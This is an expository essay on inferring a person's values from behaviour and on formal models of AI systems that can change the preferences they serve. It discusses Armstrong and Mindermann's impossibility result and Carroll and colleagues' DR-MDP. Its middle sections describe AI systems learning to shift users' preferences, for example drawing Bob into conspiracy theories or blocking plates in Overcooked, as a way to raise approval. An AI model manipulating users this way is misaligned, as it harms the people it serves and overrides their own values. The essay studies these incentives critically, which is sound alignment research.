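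The second theorem in Cao and colleagues' paper generalises this. If an observer sees behaviour driven by the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, that behaviour determines the function up to an added constant, provided that some reward function fits the behaviour in both. The environments differ enough, roughly, when no difference in how much someone values being in various states could leave their choices unchanged in both. Observing two people with the same rewards but different degrees of patience can work in place of observing two environments.

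Amin and Singh show how well an observer could infer a person's values with unlimited power over the environment. Their "omnipotent experimenter" decides where every action leads. It first finds the best and worst outcomes through knockout tournaments, in which the person is given one outcome of each pair and can keep it or switch to the other. It then places every remaining outcome between those two by offering gambles. For *d* outcomes and an accuracy of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(*d*/ε). With 1,000 outcomes and an accuracy of 0.01, the experimenter needs about ten rounds to find the best outcome, ten to find the worst and seven to place the rest. With a million outcomes, it would need about twenty more rounds.

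This is the best formal result for the claim. It requires an observer to have more influence over someone's environment than Amin and Singh consider realistic, but here we are assuming total control. An AI with complete information wouldn't have to run the experiments, because it would know all Ana's dispositions and could predict what she would choose in each one.

Much weaker observers can also do well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can choose only from a fixed set of environments. A robotics lab, for example, can change the weight or friction of the objects people handle. The learner tries each environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, then keeps choosing the one from which it has the most left to learn. After *n* rounds, its loss in the worst of these environments shrinks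 roughly as 1/*n*, however many environments there are. In tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

An AI may not need the exact reward function, as long as its estimate leads to good decisions in new circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing someone in suitably different environments can guarantee such an estimate, even if the reward function isn't fully identified.

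### What remains after every experiment

Amin and Singh's experimenter can never learn the scale or the starting point of someone's rewards. A person whose four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one for whom they are worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, in every possible environment. This is harmless for most purposes, because both sets of numbers give the same ranking of Ana's options and of every gamble over them.

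The scale does matter when an AI has to add up the ratings of different people, or of the different people Ana might become on reflection, as in the calculation about studying abroad. No experiment on any of these people would show how to convert one's ratings into another's. Cao and colleagues' theorem fixes the scale only by assuming that the observer knows λ, so rewards are measured relative to the randomness of a person's choices. An AI that compared people this way would treat decisive people as caring more than hesitant ones.

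The experimenter can also mistake someone who cares about nothing for someone who cares a great deal. If all outcomes are worth the same to Ana, any behaviour is optimal for her, including a devoted musician's. Amin and Singh don't require their method to get this case right.

Inference is also limited if the available environments are too alike. Villin and colleagues point out that when a difference between two reward functions never affects someone's choices, no number of demonstrations will reveal it. An AI that could only watch Ana at home might never learn how much she would give up to play in an orchestra.

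All these results assume that the person chooses well, or that the observer knows how the person's choices go wrong. They also assume that the person takes each choice at face value. If Ana worked out that refusing gambles brought better offers, her refusals would partly reflect her strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that when people respond to each other's strategies, it can be impossible to recover the exact reward function from one fixed pair of strategies. Complete information helps here, since the AI would know that Ana was bargaining. It helps much less if she is simply inconsistent.

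### The lottery and the reworded lottery

Amin and Singh's gambles show how this happens. Set Ana's best outcome, playing in a quartet for the rest of her life, at 1, and her worst, never hearing music again, at 0. To find out what a life of playing alone is worth to her, the AI offers her a choice between that life for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of the quartet and a 50% chance of no music. She chooses to play alone, so playing alone is worth more than 0.5. She takes the gamble when the chance of the quartet is 75%, so playing alone is worth less than 0.75. The AI keeps adjusting the chance between these two values until she is indifferent, at 60%. If she is rational, playing alone is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

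So far the AI has described each gamble by the risk of losing music. When it describes the same gambles by the chance of getting the quartet, Ana becomes indifferent at 40%, so playing alone is now worth 0.4. Psychologists have found that wording shifts people's choices in much this way.

The AI's decision depends on which figure is her value. If it is 0.6, the AI should turn down an even chance of the quartet on her behalf, and if it is 0.4, the AI should accept. Averaging the two would assume that both wordings distort her judgement equally. Even if the AI tried a thousand other wordings and learned exactly how each one affects her, it would still have to decide which of her responses to count as mistakes.

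### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give this problem a general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. They assume the observer can already predict perfectly what the person will do in every situation, so watching for longer couldn't teach it anything.

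Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly what the person does. The three pairs of planner and reward function below all fit Ana's two evenings in ten under the same formula as before.

| Reading of Ana | What she values | How she decides | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film lover | Films, by 1.39 points | She usually picks what she values more | Leave her alone |
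| Tired violinist | The violin, by 1 point | At eight in the evening, tiredness counts against the violin like a loss of 2.39 points | Help her practise |
| Creature of habit | Neither | She follows a routine that includes some violin | Nothing it does matters |

We could offer Ana the choice in the morning, when she isn't tired. If she then commits herself to the violin, the tired violinist looks like the right reading. But it could also be that she values planning to play when it's morning and watching films when it's evening, and gets what she wants both times. Each new observation rules out some pairs of planner and reward function, but some version of each reading will survive because we can always adjust the planner or the reward function to fit.

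A fourth reading reverses all the signs, so Ana hates films and her planner steers her towards what she hates. This fits her behaviour as well as the reading in which she loves films, though nobody would believe it.

Without some way of excluding such readings, an AI can't limit the harm it might do. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show this. In a simplified version, one reward function scores the lives available to Ana from 0 to 100, and its opposite gives each life 100 minus that score. A life that scores 70 by the first function is 30 points short of the best life by that function and 70 points short by the second. The two shortfalls always add up to 100, so whichever life the AI picks may be at least 50 points short.

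### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer simpler ones. It would be natural for an AI to do the same with Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler pairs leads the AI to the wrong ones.

Suppose the shortest complete description of Ana's behaviour takes a billion bits. A pair of planner and reward function that reproduces her behaviour can't be much shorter, because the pair is itself a complete description of that behaviour. The creature-of-habit pair needs the same billion bits plus a few to specify that she values nothing, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. Another pair, in which Ana values doing exactly what she does at each moment and her planner always picks the most rewarding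 next action, is nearly as short.

On either of these simple readings, Ana never makes a mistake, so an AI could not satisfy her values better than she does. If the signs in the second pair are reversed, everything she does is a mistake, and the AI should make her do something else every time. The claim needs a reading between these, on which Ana usually does what she values but sometimes fails.

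Such a reading has to specify how far each action reflects her values and how far it reflects error. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that this takes a great deal of extra information. They point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so a full account of someone's errors would need a lot of detail. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate values from errors without agreeing on one. This makes the conjecture plausible, though the long search is only moderate evidence that no simple way exists.

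The sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the length of a program, so an AI can't tell Ana's values from their opposites by looking for the simplest program. It could rule out the reading on which she hates films by making the very modest assumption that people tend to pursue what they value.

Ruling out the other bad readings is harder. One could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out treating Ana as a creature of habit with no values. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that other absurd pairs would still pass. For example, an AI could treat Ana as a creature of habit on some days and as someone who always gets exactly what she wants on the rest. Their result also depends on a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that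 gives the right pair a very short name, but they would already need to know the right pair.

### When the model of a person's mistakes is wrong

Most practical methods avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner, usually one that makes random errors. A good fit to the person's behaviour is weak evidence for this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the model can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. It also notes that when the model is wrong, the reward function it yields may not be the person's own.

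Observing people in several environments can at least show that a model of them is wrong. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no single reward function fits two environments, and the reworded lottery is one. The AI then learns that Ana doesn't choose the way it assumed, but it can't learn from the theorem what to assume instead.

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to people who choose imperfectly, with an additional error proportional to how far the person falls short of the best available choices. This helps if the shortfall is small, but to find out how far Ana falls short, the AI would need to know her reward function, which is what it is trying to learn.

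*Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate (2024), argues that it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour. Researchers have responded with more flexible models. For example, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the reliability parameter β from one context to another, so that an AI learns less from choices that bias has probably distorted.

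This could work well where everyone agrees about the bias, but in Ana's case the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose she says on eight of ten mornings that she wants to play the violin that evening, but watches films on eight of the ten evenings. If the AI treats both kinds of evidence as equally reliable, the violin and films tie. If it sets β at 1 for the mornings and 0.1 for the evenings, its best estimate puts the violin 1.19 points ahead. Swapping the two settings puts films 1.19 points ahead, based on the same twenty observations.

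The AI could learn the right weights from cases in which it already knows what someone wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people's behaviour relates to their rewards from such cases, and cites earlier work that estimated drivers' skill using the fact that they don't want to hit obstacles. This seems the most promising of the technical approaches. It still needs somebody to say what people want in the training cases. That is easy with obstacles, because nearly everyone agrees about them, but if people are torn between music and films, whoever labels the cases has the difficult task of working out what each person wants.

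Values are also harder to infer when a person is still discovering what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods that allow for people's errors assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. If Ana tries jazz for a month and then gives it up, such a method would treat that month as noisy evidence that she likes jazz.

An AI with total control could also make its assumption true. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which teaching people about a particular model of preference moved their stated preferences towards it. The aim was cleaner data for training AI. An AI could coach Ana until she gave 0.6 under every wording of the lottery. Her answers would then fit one reward function perfectly, but a different coach might have led her to settle on 0.4.

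### What thoughts add to behaviour

So far we have considered only what Ana does or would do. Complete information also includes what she thinks and feels, which can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. For example, Ana may practise rarely because she doesn't care about music or because she believes she will never improve. An AI that could read her beliefs directly would know which explanation was true. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour reveals about people's and machines' models of the world, as well as their goals.

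Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside someone also reveals what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confidence that he has the tens, and call so that he can enjoy a big win. The call fits both explanations, even though her reward function in one is exactly the negative of her reward function in the other.

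Now suppose the AI can read the procedure that Alice follows. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Either procedure leaves little doubt about what she wants, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance. Philosophers call the question of what gives such labels their meaning the symbol grounding problem. A human brain has no such labels, so an AI with only a record of firing neurons would first have to work out what their activity represents.

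The claim assumes this work is done, because complete information includes thoughts and feelings as well as neurons. This helps a great deal. If Ana spends ten minutes each evening deciding between the violin and a film, she isn't choosing out of habit. If she never feels any dislike of films, it would be absurd to conclude that she hates them.

Strictly speaking, the one-line proof still holds when the AI knows Ana's thoughts. The AI can count her thoughts as part of what she does, and there is still a planner that produces the same thoughts and actions whatever she values. With that planner, she could long for music every night and value nothing. We can reasonably dismiss this possibility, but only by assuming that longing is a sign of valuing. That is a very good assumption about how minds express values, and the AI should make it.

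Whether Ana is a film lover or a tired violinist is harder to settle this way. Suppose she feels guilty about the violin at eight o'clock and relieved when the film begins. The AI can trace the guilt to something her teacher said when she was nine and the relief to a long day at work. The guilt may come from a love of music that persists despite her tiredness, or from her teacher's ambition, which she never quite shook off. More detail about her neurons would give the AI a better account of where each feeling came from and what it causes, but that account could fit both readings.

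The AI would find it easier to identify Ana's values if her brain kept them separate from the rest of her thinking. Many chess programs are designed with one part that scores positions and another that searches through possible moves, so a programmer can read off the program's goal and see where the search went wrong. If the brain has a part that scores outcomes in a similar way, a complete scan could answer much of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If wanting, habit, effort and judgement are mixed together throughout the brain, somebody has to decide what counts as Ana's values and what counts as error.

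### Where the missing assumption could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra ingredient a normative assumption. It is a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply it. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. To calculate the probability of Ana's behaviour if she has reward function R, the AI takes each possible planner, multiplies the probability that it would produce the behaviour from R by how plausible the planner was before the AI saw any of her behaviour, and adds up the results. The AI can't learn those initial plausibilities from anything she does.

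One could reply that people solve this problem every day. Ana's brother sees her put on a film, sigh and glance at her violin case, and concludes that she would rather be playing but is tired. He doesn't consider that she might hate films and always act against her wishes. An AI that had learned how people interpret each other could reach the same conclusion, so perhaps ordinary interpretation already supplies what is missing according to the theorem.

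Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this and often agree. They explain the agreement by shared normative assumptions, which people must bring to the evidence because the theorem applies to human observers too. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. An AI can learn people's shared assumptions from observation, as it can learn the rules of a language. But the fact that people would call Ana tired isn't by itself a reason to treat "tired" as the correct answer. The AI, or whoever builds it, has to decide to trust ordinary interpretation.

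That decision is easy to defend where interpreters agree. No sensible observer would take seriously the readings that make the theorem so striking, and it would be odd to refuse Ana help because of them. The theorem is hardly an obstacle for an AI that fetches her glasses or reminds her to buy strings.

But the claim depends on cases where the AI overrules Ana, and interpreters often disagree about those cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If seven of Ana's ten closest friends think she is a tired violinist, and three think she likes the idea of playing more than she likes playing, the AI can predict all ten opinions exactly but must still choose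 between them. If it goes with the majority, "better" means better according to most of her friends.

The assumption could instead come from theories of the mind. Some researchers treat apparent biases as sensible ways of using limited mental resources in the conditions people evolved for, which would give the AI a principled starting point for separating errors from values. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that this approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which doesn't seem true of someone who wants to play string quartets.

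Ana's own interpretation has a better claim than either, because the AI is supposed to be serving her values. Before handing over control, she could tell it which of her choices to count and which to treat as lapses. This would also be a normative assumption, but it would be hers. It wouldn't be fully stable, though. People's judgements about their own values can change even with the order of the questions, so hers might change if she reflected on her teacher and her mother in a different order next month. Her answer might also depend on when the AI asked. On a Sunday morning, she would probably tell it to ignore the films, but on a Tuesday evening, with one about to start, she might want it to disregard her Sunday answer and count them.

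## Mathematical models of a system that can change the preferences it serves

Suppose the AI solves this problem and knows exactly how Ana would score any evening, whether she were asked on a Sunday morning or a Tuesday night. It then has two reward functions for one person, and what it does each day affects which of them she holds. Most alignment methods assume that a person has a single reward function that never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) instead uses a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) to model an AI serving someone whose preferences it can change.

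In the model, the AI already knows every reward function the person could come to have and what would lead to each. Nobody could learn all of this in practice, but an AI with complete information would come close, so the model shows which problems would remain even then.

### How the model works

In the Markov decision processes of inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts and a machine watches. Here the AI acts and the person judges. A DR-MDP has five parts:

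- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include whatever affects their judgement of the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the AI's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives to that action and its result when they are in cognitive state θ

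In each cognitive state, a person can score everything the AI might do, including what it does while they are in a different cognitive state. On Sunday morning, for example, Ana can already score what the AI will do on Tuesday night. Each action therefore has as many scores as there are cognitive states, and the model does not specify which of them to count.

A reward function is reachable if the AI has some policy that might lead the person to hold it. Sometimes one policy has the highest expected total by every reachable reward function, so it doesn't matter which of them is used to compare policies. When no policy does, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*. The more power the AI has over Ana, the more likely her case is to be ambiguous. A music app might be able to make her like jazz slightly more, but an AI that controlled everything she sensed could perhaps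 make her hate music, and no policy would then be best by both her present standards and the ones the AI could give her.

One could try to remove the ambiguity by treating Ana's tiredness as part of her situation, like the weather, so that a single reward function favours films when she is tired and the violin when she is rested. This is always mathematically possible, but only after somebody has decided how to score whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process that keeps the history in its state then has the same best policies. One option is to score each evening by how Ana feels that evening, but this can go badly wrong.

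### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI either shows him some or does nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" cognitive state, in which he wants more, while doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state.

By Bob's natural preferences, each step at which the AI shows him conspiracy theories scores −100, and each step at which it does nothing scores 10. By his influenced preferences, the scores are 100 and −100. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals over five steps are:

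| Standard | AI always shows conspiracy theories | AI always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural preferences throughout | −500 | 50 |
| Influenced preferences throughout | 500 | −500 |
| Whichever preferences he has at each step | 300 | 50 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because Bob's two sets of preferences favour opposite policies. The last row uses a standard that Carroll and colleagues call "real-time reward", which judges each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. This standard favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist, though it may look like a fair compromise. His natural preferences count only once, when the AI first shows him the material. After that he approves, so the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300.

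Over H steps, influencing Bob scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, 20 to 0, but influence scores higher over three, 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 points with each further step. An AI that picks the option with the highest total approval from Bob will therefore influence him whenever there are at least three steps, even if it has no interest in conspiracy theories.

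Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because he gains 100 at every later step, assumes that 100 points mean the same thing in both of his cognitive states. No experiment on his choices could establish this. If his scores after being influenced were worth only a fifth as much, influence would total −20 over five steps, and doing nothing would score higher. The AI would then influence Bob only if it planned at least 13 steps ahead.

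Bob's natural preferences could also be stronger than in the example. If he cares about his whole future, perhaps he should score the first conspiracy theory at −1,000 to stop the AI from ever starting. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and the escalation between the two versions of Bob would never end.

Real-time reward can even favour a policy that is worse by every standard the person might hold. In another example, under their natural preferences, a person scores inaction by the AI at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Inaction scores higher either way, yet over five steps the AI earns the most reward by influencing the person four times and then stopping. The total is 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, compared with 25 for leaving them alone. A hedonist might accept this policy if the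 numbers measured pleasure, but it is hard to see how it serves the person if the numbers measure what they want from the AI.

### Making preferences easier to satisfy

Bob's case is an example of a general incentive. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases with two reward functions, where each action has a predictable result and the AI can permanently change the person's reward function from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

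This is because the change does limited harm, while its benefit keeps growing. Suppose Ana would score her evenings at 60 on average if the AI left her alone, and at 61 if it made her love films. Even if she lost 1,000 points to confusion and regret, the AI would make up the loss in 1,000 evenings, which is less than three years. A one-point difference is enough to favor the change, whatever Ana thinks of it beforehand.

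Carroll and colleagues also illustrate this with *Overcooked*, a video game in which a human and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. The human gets points for the soup, plus up to one point of enjoyment for each item they deliver, depending on how much they like that task. Doing a task makes them like it more, and each onion they deliver moves their taste halfway toward liking only onion delivery.

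A player who cares only about plates can get one extra point per soup, while a player who cares only about onions can get three. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the human gives up and starts carrying onions. The human ends up enjoying the game more, but the soup is no better and they have lost their original preference. Their new liking for onions is an engineered preference, which the robot produced just by blocking the plates.

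### Locking preferences in

The obvious remedy is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. The AI would then gain nothing from making him easier to please, and if he started in his natural state, it would leave him alone.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way. Suppose he loses interest by chance in the third week. The AI still uses his initial preferences, which score showing him conspiracy theories at 100 and leaving him alone at −100, so it draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The same thing happens if another AI produced his initial preferences, because a reward function contains no record of its origin. Asking Bob about his preferences again every month may not help, because if the AI has kept him interested in conspiracy theories, he will say he wants more.

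In a less exotic example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie wants at the start of his treatment. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

Lock-in isn't always bad, though. For example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Many people would want the assistant to hold her to the original request, at least for a while. But an assistant that aims only at her eventual satisfaction may achieve more of it by soothing her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt.

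### The man who wanted to be a poet

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences doesn't even stop it from changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet.

An AI that serves Derek's initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. Living as a poet changes what he wants, although the AI did not aim for this. He now scores his life at −10 per step, which totals −1,000 after 100 steps.

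Carroll and colleagues count this as a bad result, though they accept that readers may disagree with such judgments. It is less clearly bad than what happens to Bob. A hedonist would say the AI has ruined Derek's life. But Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so a desire theorist who gives priority to ambitions about a whole life could say he got what was good for him.

The example is also a problem for the view that a person's true values are the ones they hold in one particular cognitive state. Suppose the AI somehow knew that Derek's ambition was correct and his later unhappiness was a mistake. To satisfy his true values, it would have to turn him into someone who no longer held them, so he would not endorse the life he ended up with even though the AI had found and fulfilled the right values.

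### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which scores count. In the table, "inaction" is what would happen if the AI did nothing.

| Notion of alignment | What the AI aims for | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total, scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone | Permits unwanted influence |
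| Final reward | The highest total by the preferences the person ends up with | Influences him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Permits even more influence, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The highest total by the preferences the person starts with | Keeps him as he starts | Makes him a poet | Locks preferences in, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total, scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had under inaction | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Permits some unwanted influence |
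| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward, provided preferences develop just as they would under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids nearly all action |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the next step alone, by current preferences | Keeps him as he is | Makes him a poet | Permits some unwanted influence, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | The highest total by one set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still change those preferences |
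| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction by every reachable set of preferences | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often forbids all action |

Under final reward, the AI makes Derek a poet for the whole period and lets him stop only at the last step. He then longs to be a poet again and looks back on the years of poetry with approval. He was miserable for nearly all of them, but his scores from that time don't count.

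Existing systems and proposals resemble several of these notions. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to real-time reward, because clicks record what users want at the moment they click. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. If each whole reply counts as a step, this training is closer to myopic reward. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward. These comparisons are informal and depend on simplifying assumptions. Without those assumptions, the learned reward function would probably mix many people's preferences at different times.

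ParetoUD is the most relevant to the claim. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total of policy π by the preferences in cognitive state θ, and π_noop for inaction. A policy π is unambiguously desirable when:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it could not improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. If inaction means leaving Ana to run her own life, the test for passing is close to a formal version of the claim. It requires the AI to serve Ana at least as well as she would serve herself, judged by any of her possible preferences.

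An AI can sometimes do better than a person by every relevant standard, even when those standards disagree about what is best. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and being stuck is the worst outcome by the standards of Taylor now, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher. An AI that pushed Taylor into either career would do better than Taylor by all three standards. So normative ambiguity doesn't refute the claim that an AI could satisfy a person's values better than the person can, because that claim doesn't require the AI to find a life that is best by every standard.

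Only inaction satisfies the condition in Bob's case, because by his natural preferences each step of influence is 110 points worse than doing nothing. The same might be true in Ana's case, because the preferences she would have in any reachable cognitive state can rule out a policy. If an AI with total control could make her resent all help, those preferences would count against helping her as she is, even if the AI never changed her that way. The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI becomes more powerful.

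It would be sensible to ignore cognitive states that only manipulation could produce, but somebody would have to decide which those are. Unanimity isn't a perfect safeguard either. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than his target. The AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD favours doing so, and Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether that is acceptable.

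### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or do nothing. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the AI to nudge her, even on days when she will be too tired to want it.

Carroll and colleagues give this case the same structure as Bob's. A nudge scores −100 when Diana is tired and 100 when she is energetic, while doing nothing scores 10 when she is tired and −100 when she is energetic. But many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone would say that it should nudge Diana. A rule based only on these scores must give the same answer in both cases. If both judgments are right, each of the eight notions must therefore be wrong about Bob or Diana, unless a human picks the privileged preferences separately in each case.

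This is a strong argument against building an AI that relies on a general formula, but it is weaker against an AI with complete information. Bob and Diana look alike only because the model leaves so much out. A fuller description would include the facts that the conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and that exercising makes Diana healthier. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends on an incomplete description, but reply that in practice nobody could include everything relevant. The AI in the claim could, but it would still need to know which of those facts make a change legitimate, and the philosophical tests for this conflict.

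### Looking less far ahead

Bob's AI influences him only when it plans at least three steps ahead, so one way to prevent this might be to build AIs that plan only for the short term. This helps in some ways. An AI that considers only five steps can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has less reason to accept an immediate loss, such as Bob's first −100, for a later gain.

An AI with a short horizon also fails to account for long-term harm. If it looks only one step ahead, it shows clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. An AI that looks further ahead avoids clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let the system learn to make users addicted, which takes more than one step.

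The best horizon may be an intermediate one. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and possible but not worthwhile from two to five. It is the best policy from six to fifteen steps and stops being worthwhile at sixteen. Shortening that AI's horizon from twenty steps to ten in the hope of making it safer would give it a reason to influence people.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks one video at a time but scores each video by how long the user is likely to keep watching afterwards. If its owners keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans far ahead. In practice, predictions are imperfect and users change, so the two policies may match only partly.

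A short horizon would be an odd choice for the AI in the claim anyway, because it would neglect the person's long-term goals. Ana wants to play in a quartet in three years, but an AI that planned only for tonight would show her a film.

### Later work and what the model leaves out

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP. They take ParetoUD as evidence that caution alone makes alignment trivial, because the safest policy is often to do nothing. Their own limit on influence is like a looser form of constrained real-time reward, so it allows more of the kind of influence a violin teacher has. It helps less with Bob, because he has no intermediate state between disliking conspiracy theories and craving them.

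Other recent papers address narrower parts of the problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours AI that learns what each user wants, but warns that it could gradually move users towards whatever is commercially or politically useful. The paper calls this "preference laundering", because the system's aims then appear to be the user's own wishes. The coaching in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* was meant to leave people's underlying reward function unchanged, but in a DR-MDP one can't assume that it stays unchanged.

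The DR-MDP examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. The examples prove that each notion of alignment can fail, but not that failures are common or that real people are as easy to change as Bob. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it. An AI might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without finding the best one. That would be enough to make it useful to Ana, though it is a lower standard than doing better than she could herself.

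The model also limits how people can express what they think about being changed. Its reward functions score the AI's actions and their results in the world, but not the change from one cognitive state to another. Ana might be happy to fall in love with films because a friend kept taking her to the cinema, but object strongly if the AI had planned it. She can register that objection only by giving a low score to the actions the AI uses to change her. If the AI only recommends one good film every Friday, she may have no reason to score any of its actions badly.

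## Experiments on how well people know and serve their own values

Whether an AI could do better than Ana also depends on how well she does on her own. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument that people do well on their own. Mill held that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and cares more about how their life turns out. He argued that other people have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case, so when they interfere in someone's private life, they will probably do it badly.

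This argument works much better against neighbours and governments than against the AI in the claim, which has complete information about Ana and means well. Mill also made an exception for ignorance. He thought a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill also argued that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself. This second argument holds up better. It is about the value of choosing, so no experiment on people's mistakes could refute it.

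The argument that people know their own values best can be tested. It would be weaker if people often misjudged how things would make them feel, or if a stranger who knew nothing about them could judge this better. It would also fail if people had no settled values on some matter, because neither they nor the AI would then have any values to know.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. People are usually right about whether an experience will be good or bad. For example, *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* points out that they can predict whether they will find sushi pleasant or disgusting. Research by Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and others suggests that they are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. The tendency to overestimate both is called the impact bias. Researchers have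 observed it for events including elections, football matches, break-ups and Christmas Day, according to *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*.

A large and general bias of this kind would strengthen the case for the AI. For example, Ana might never audition for an orchestra because she expects a rejection to hurt for months, when she would be over it in a week.

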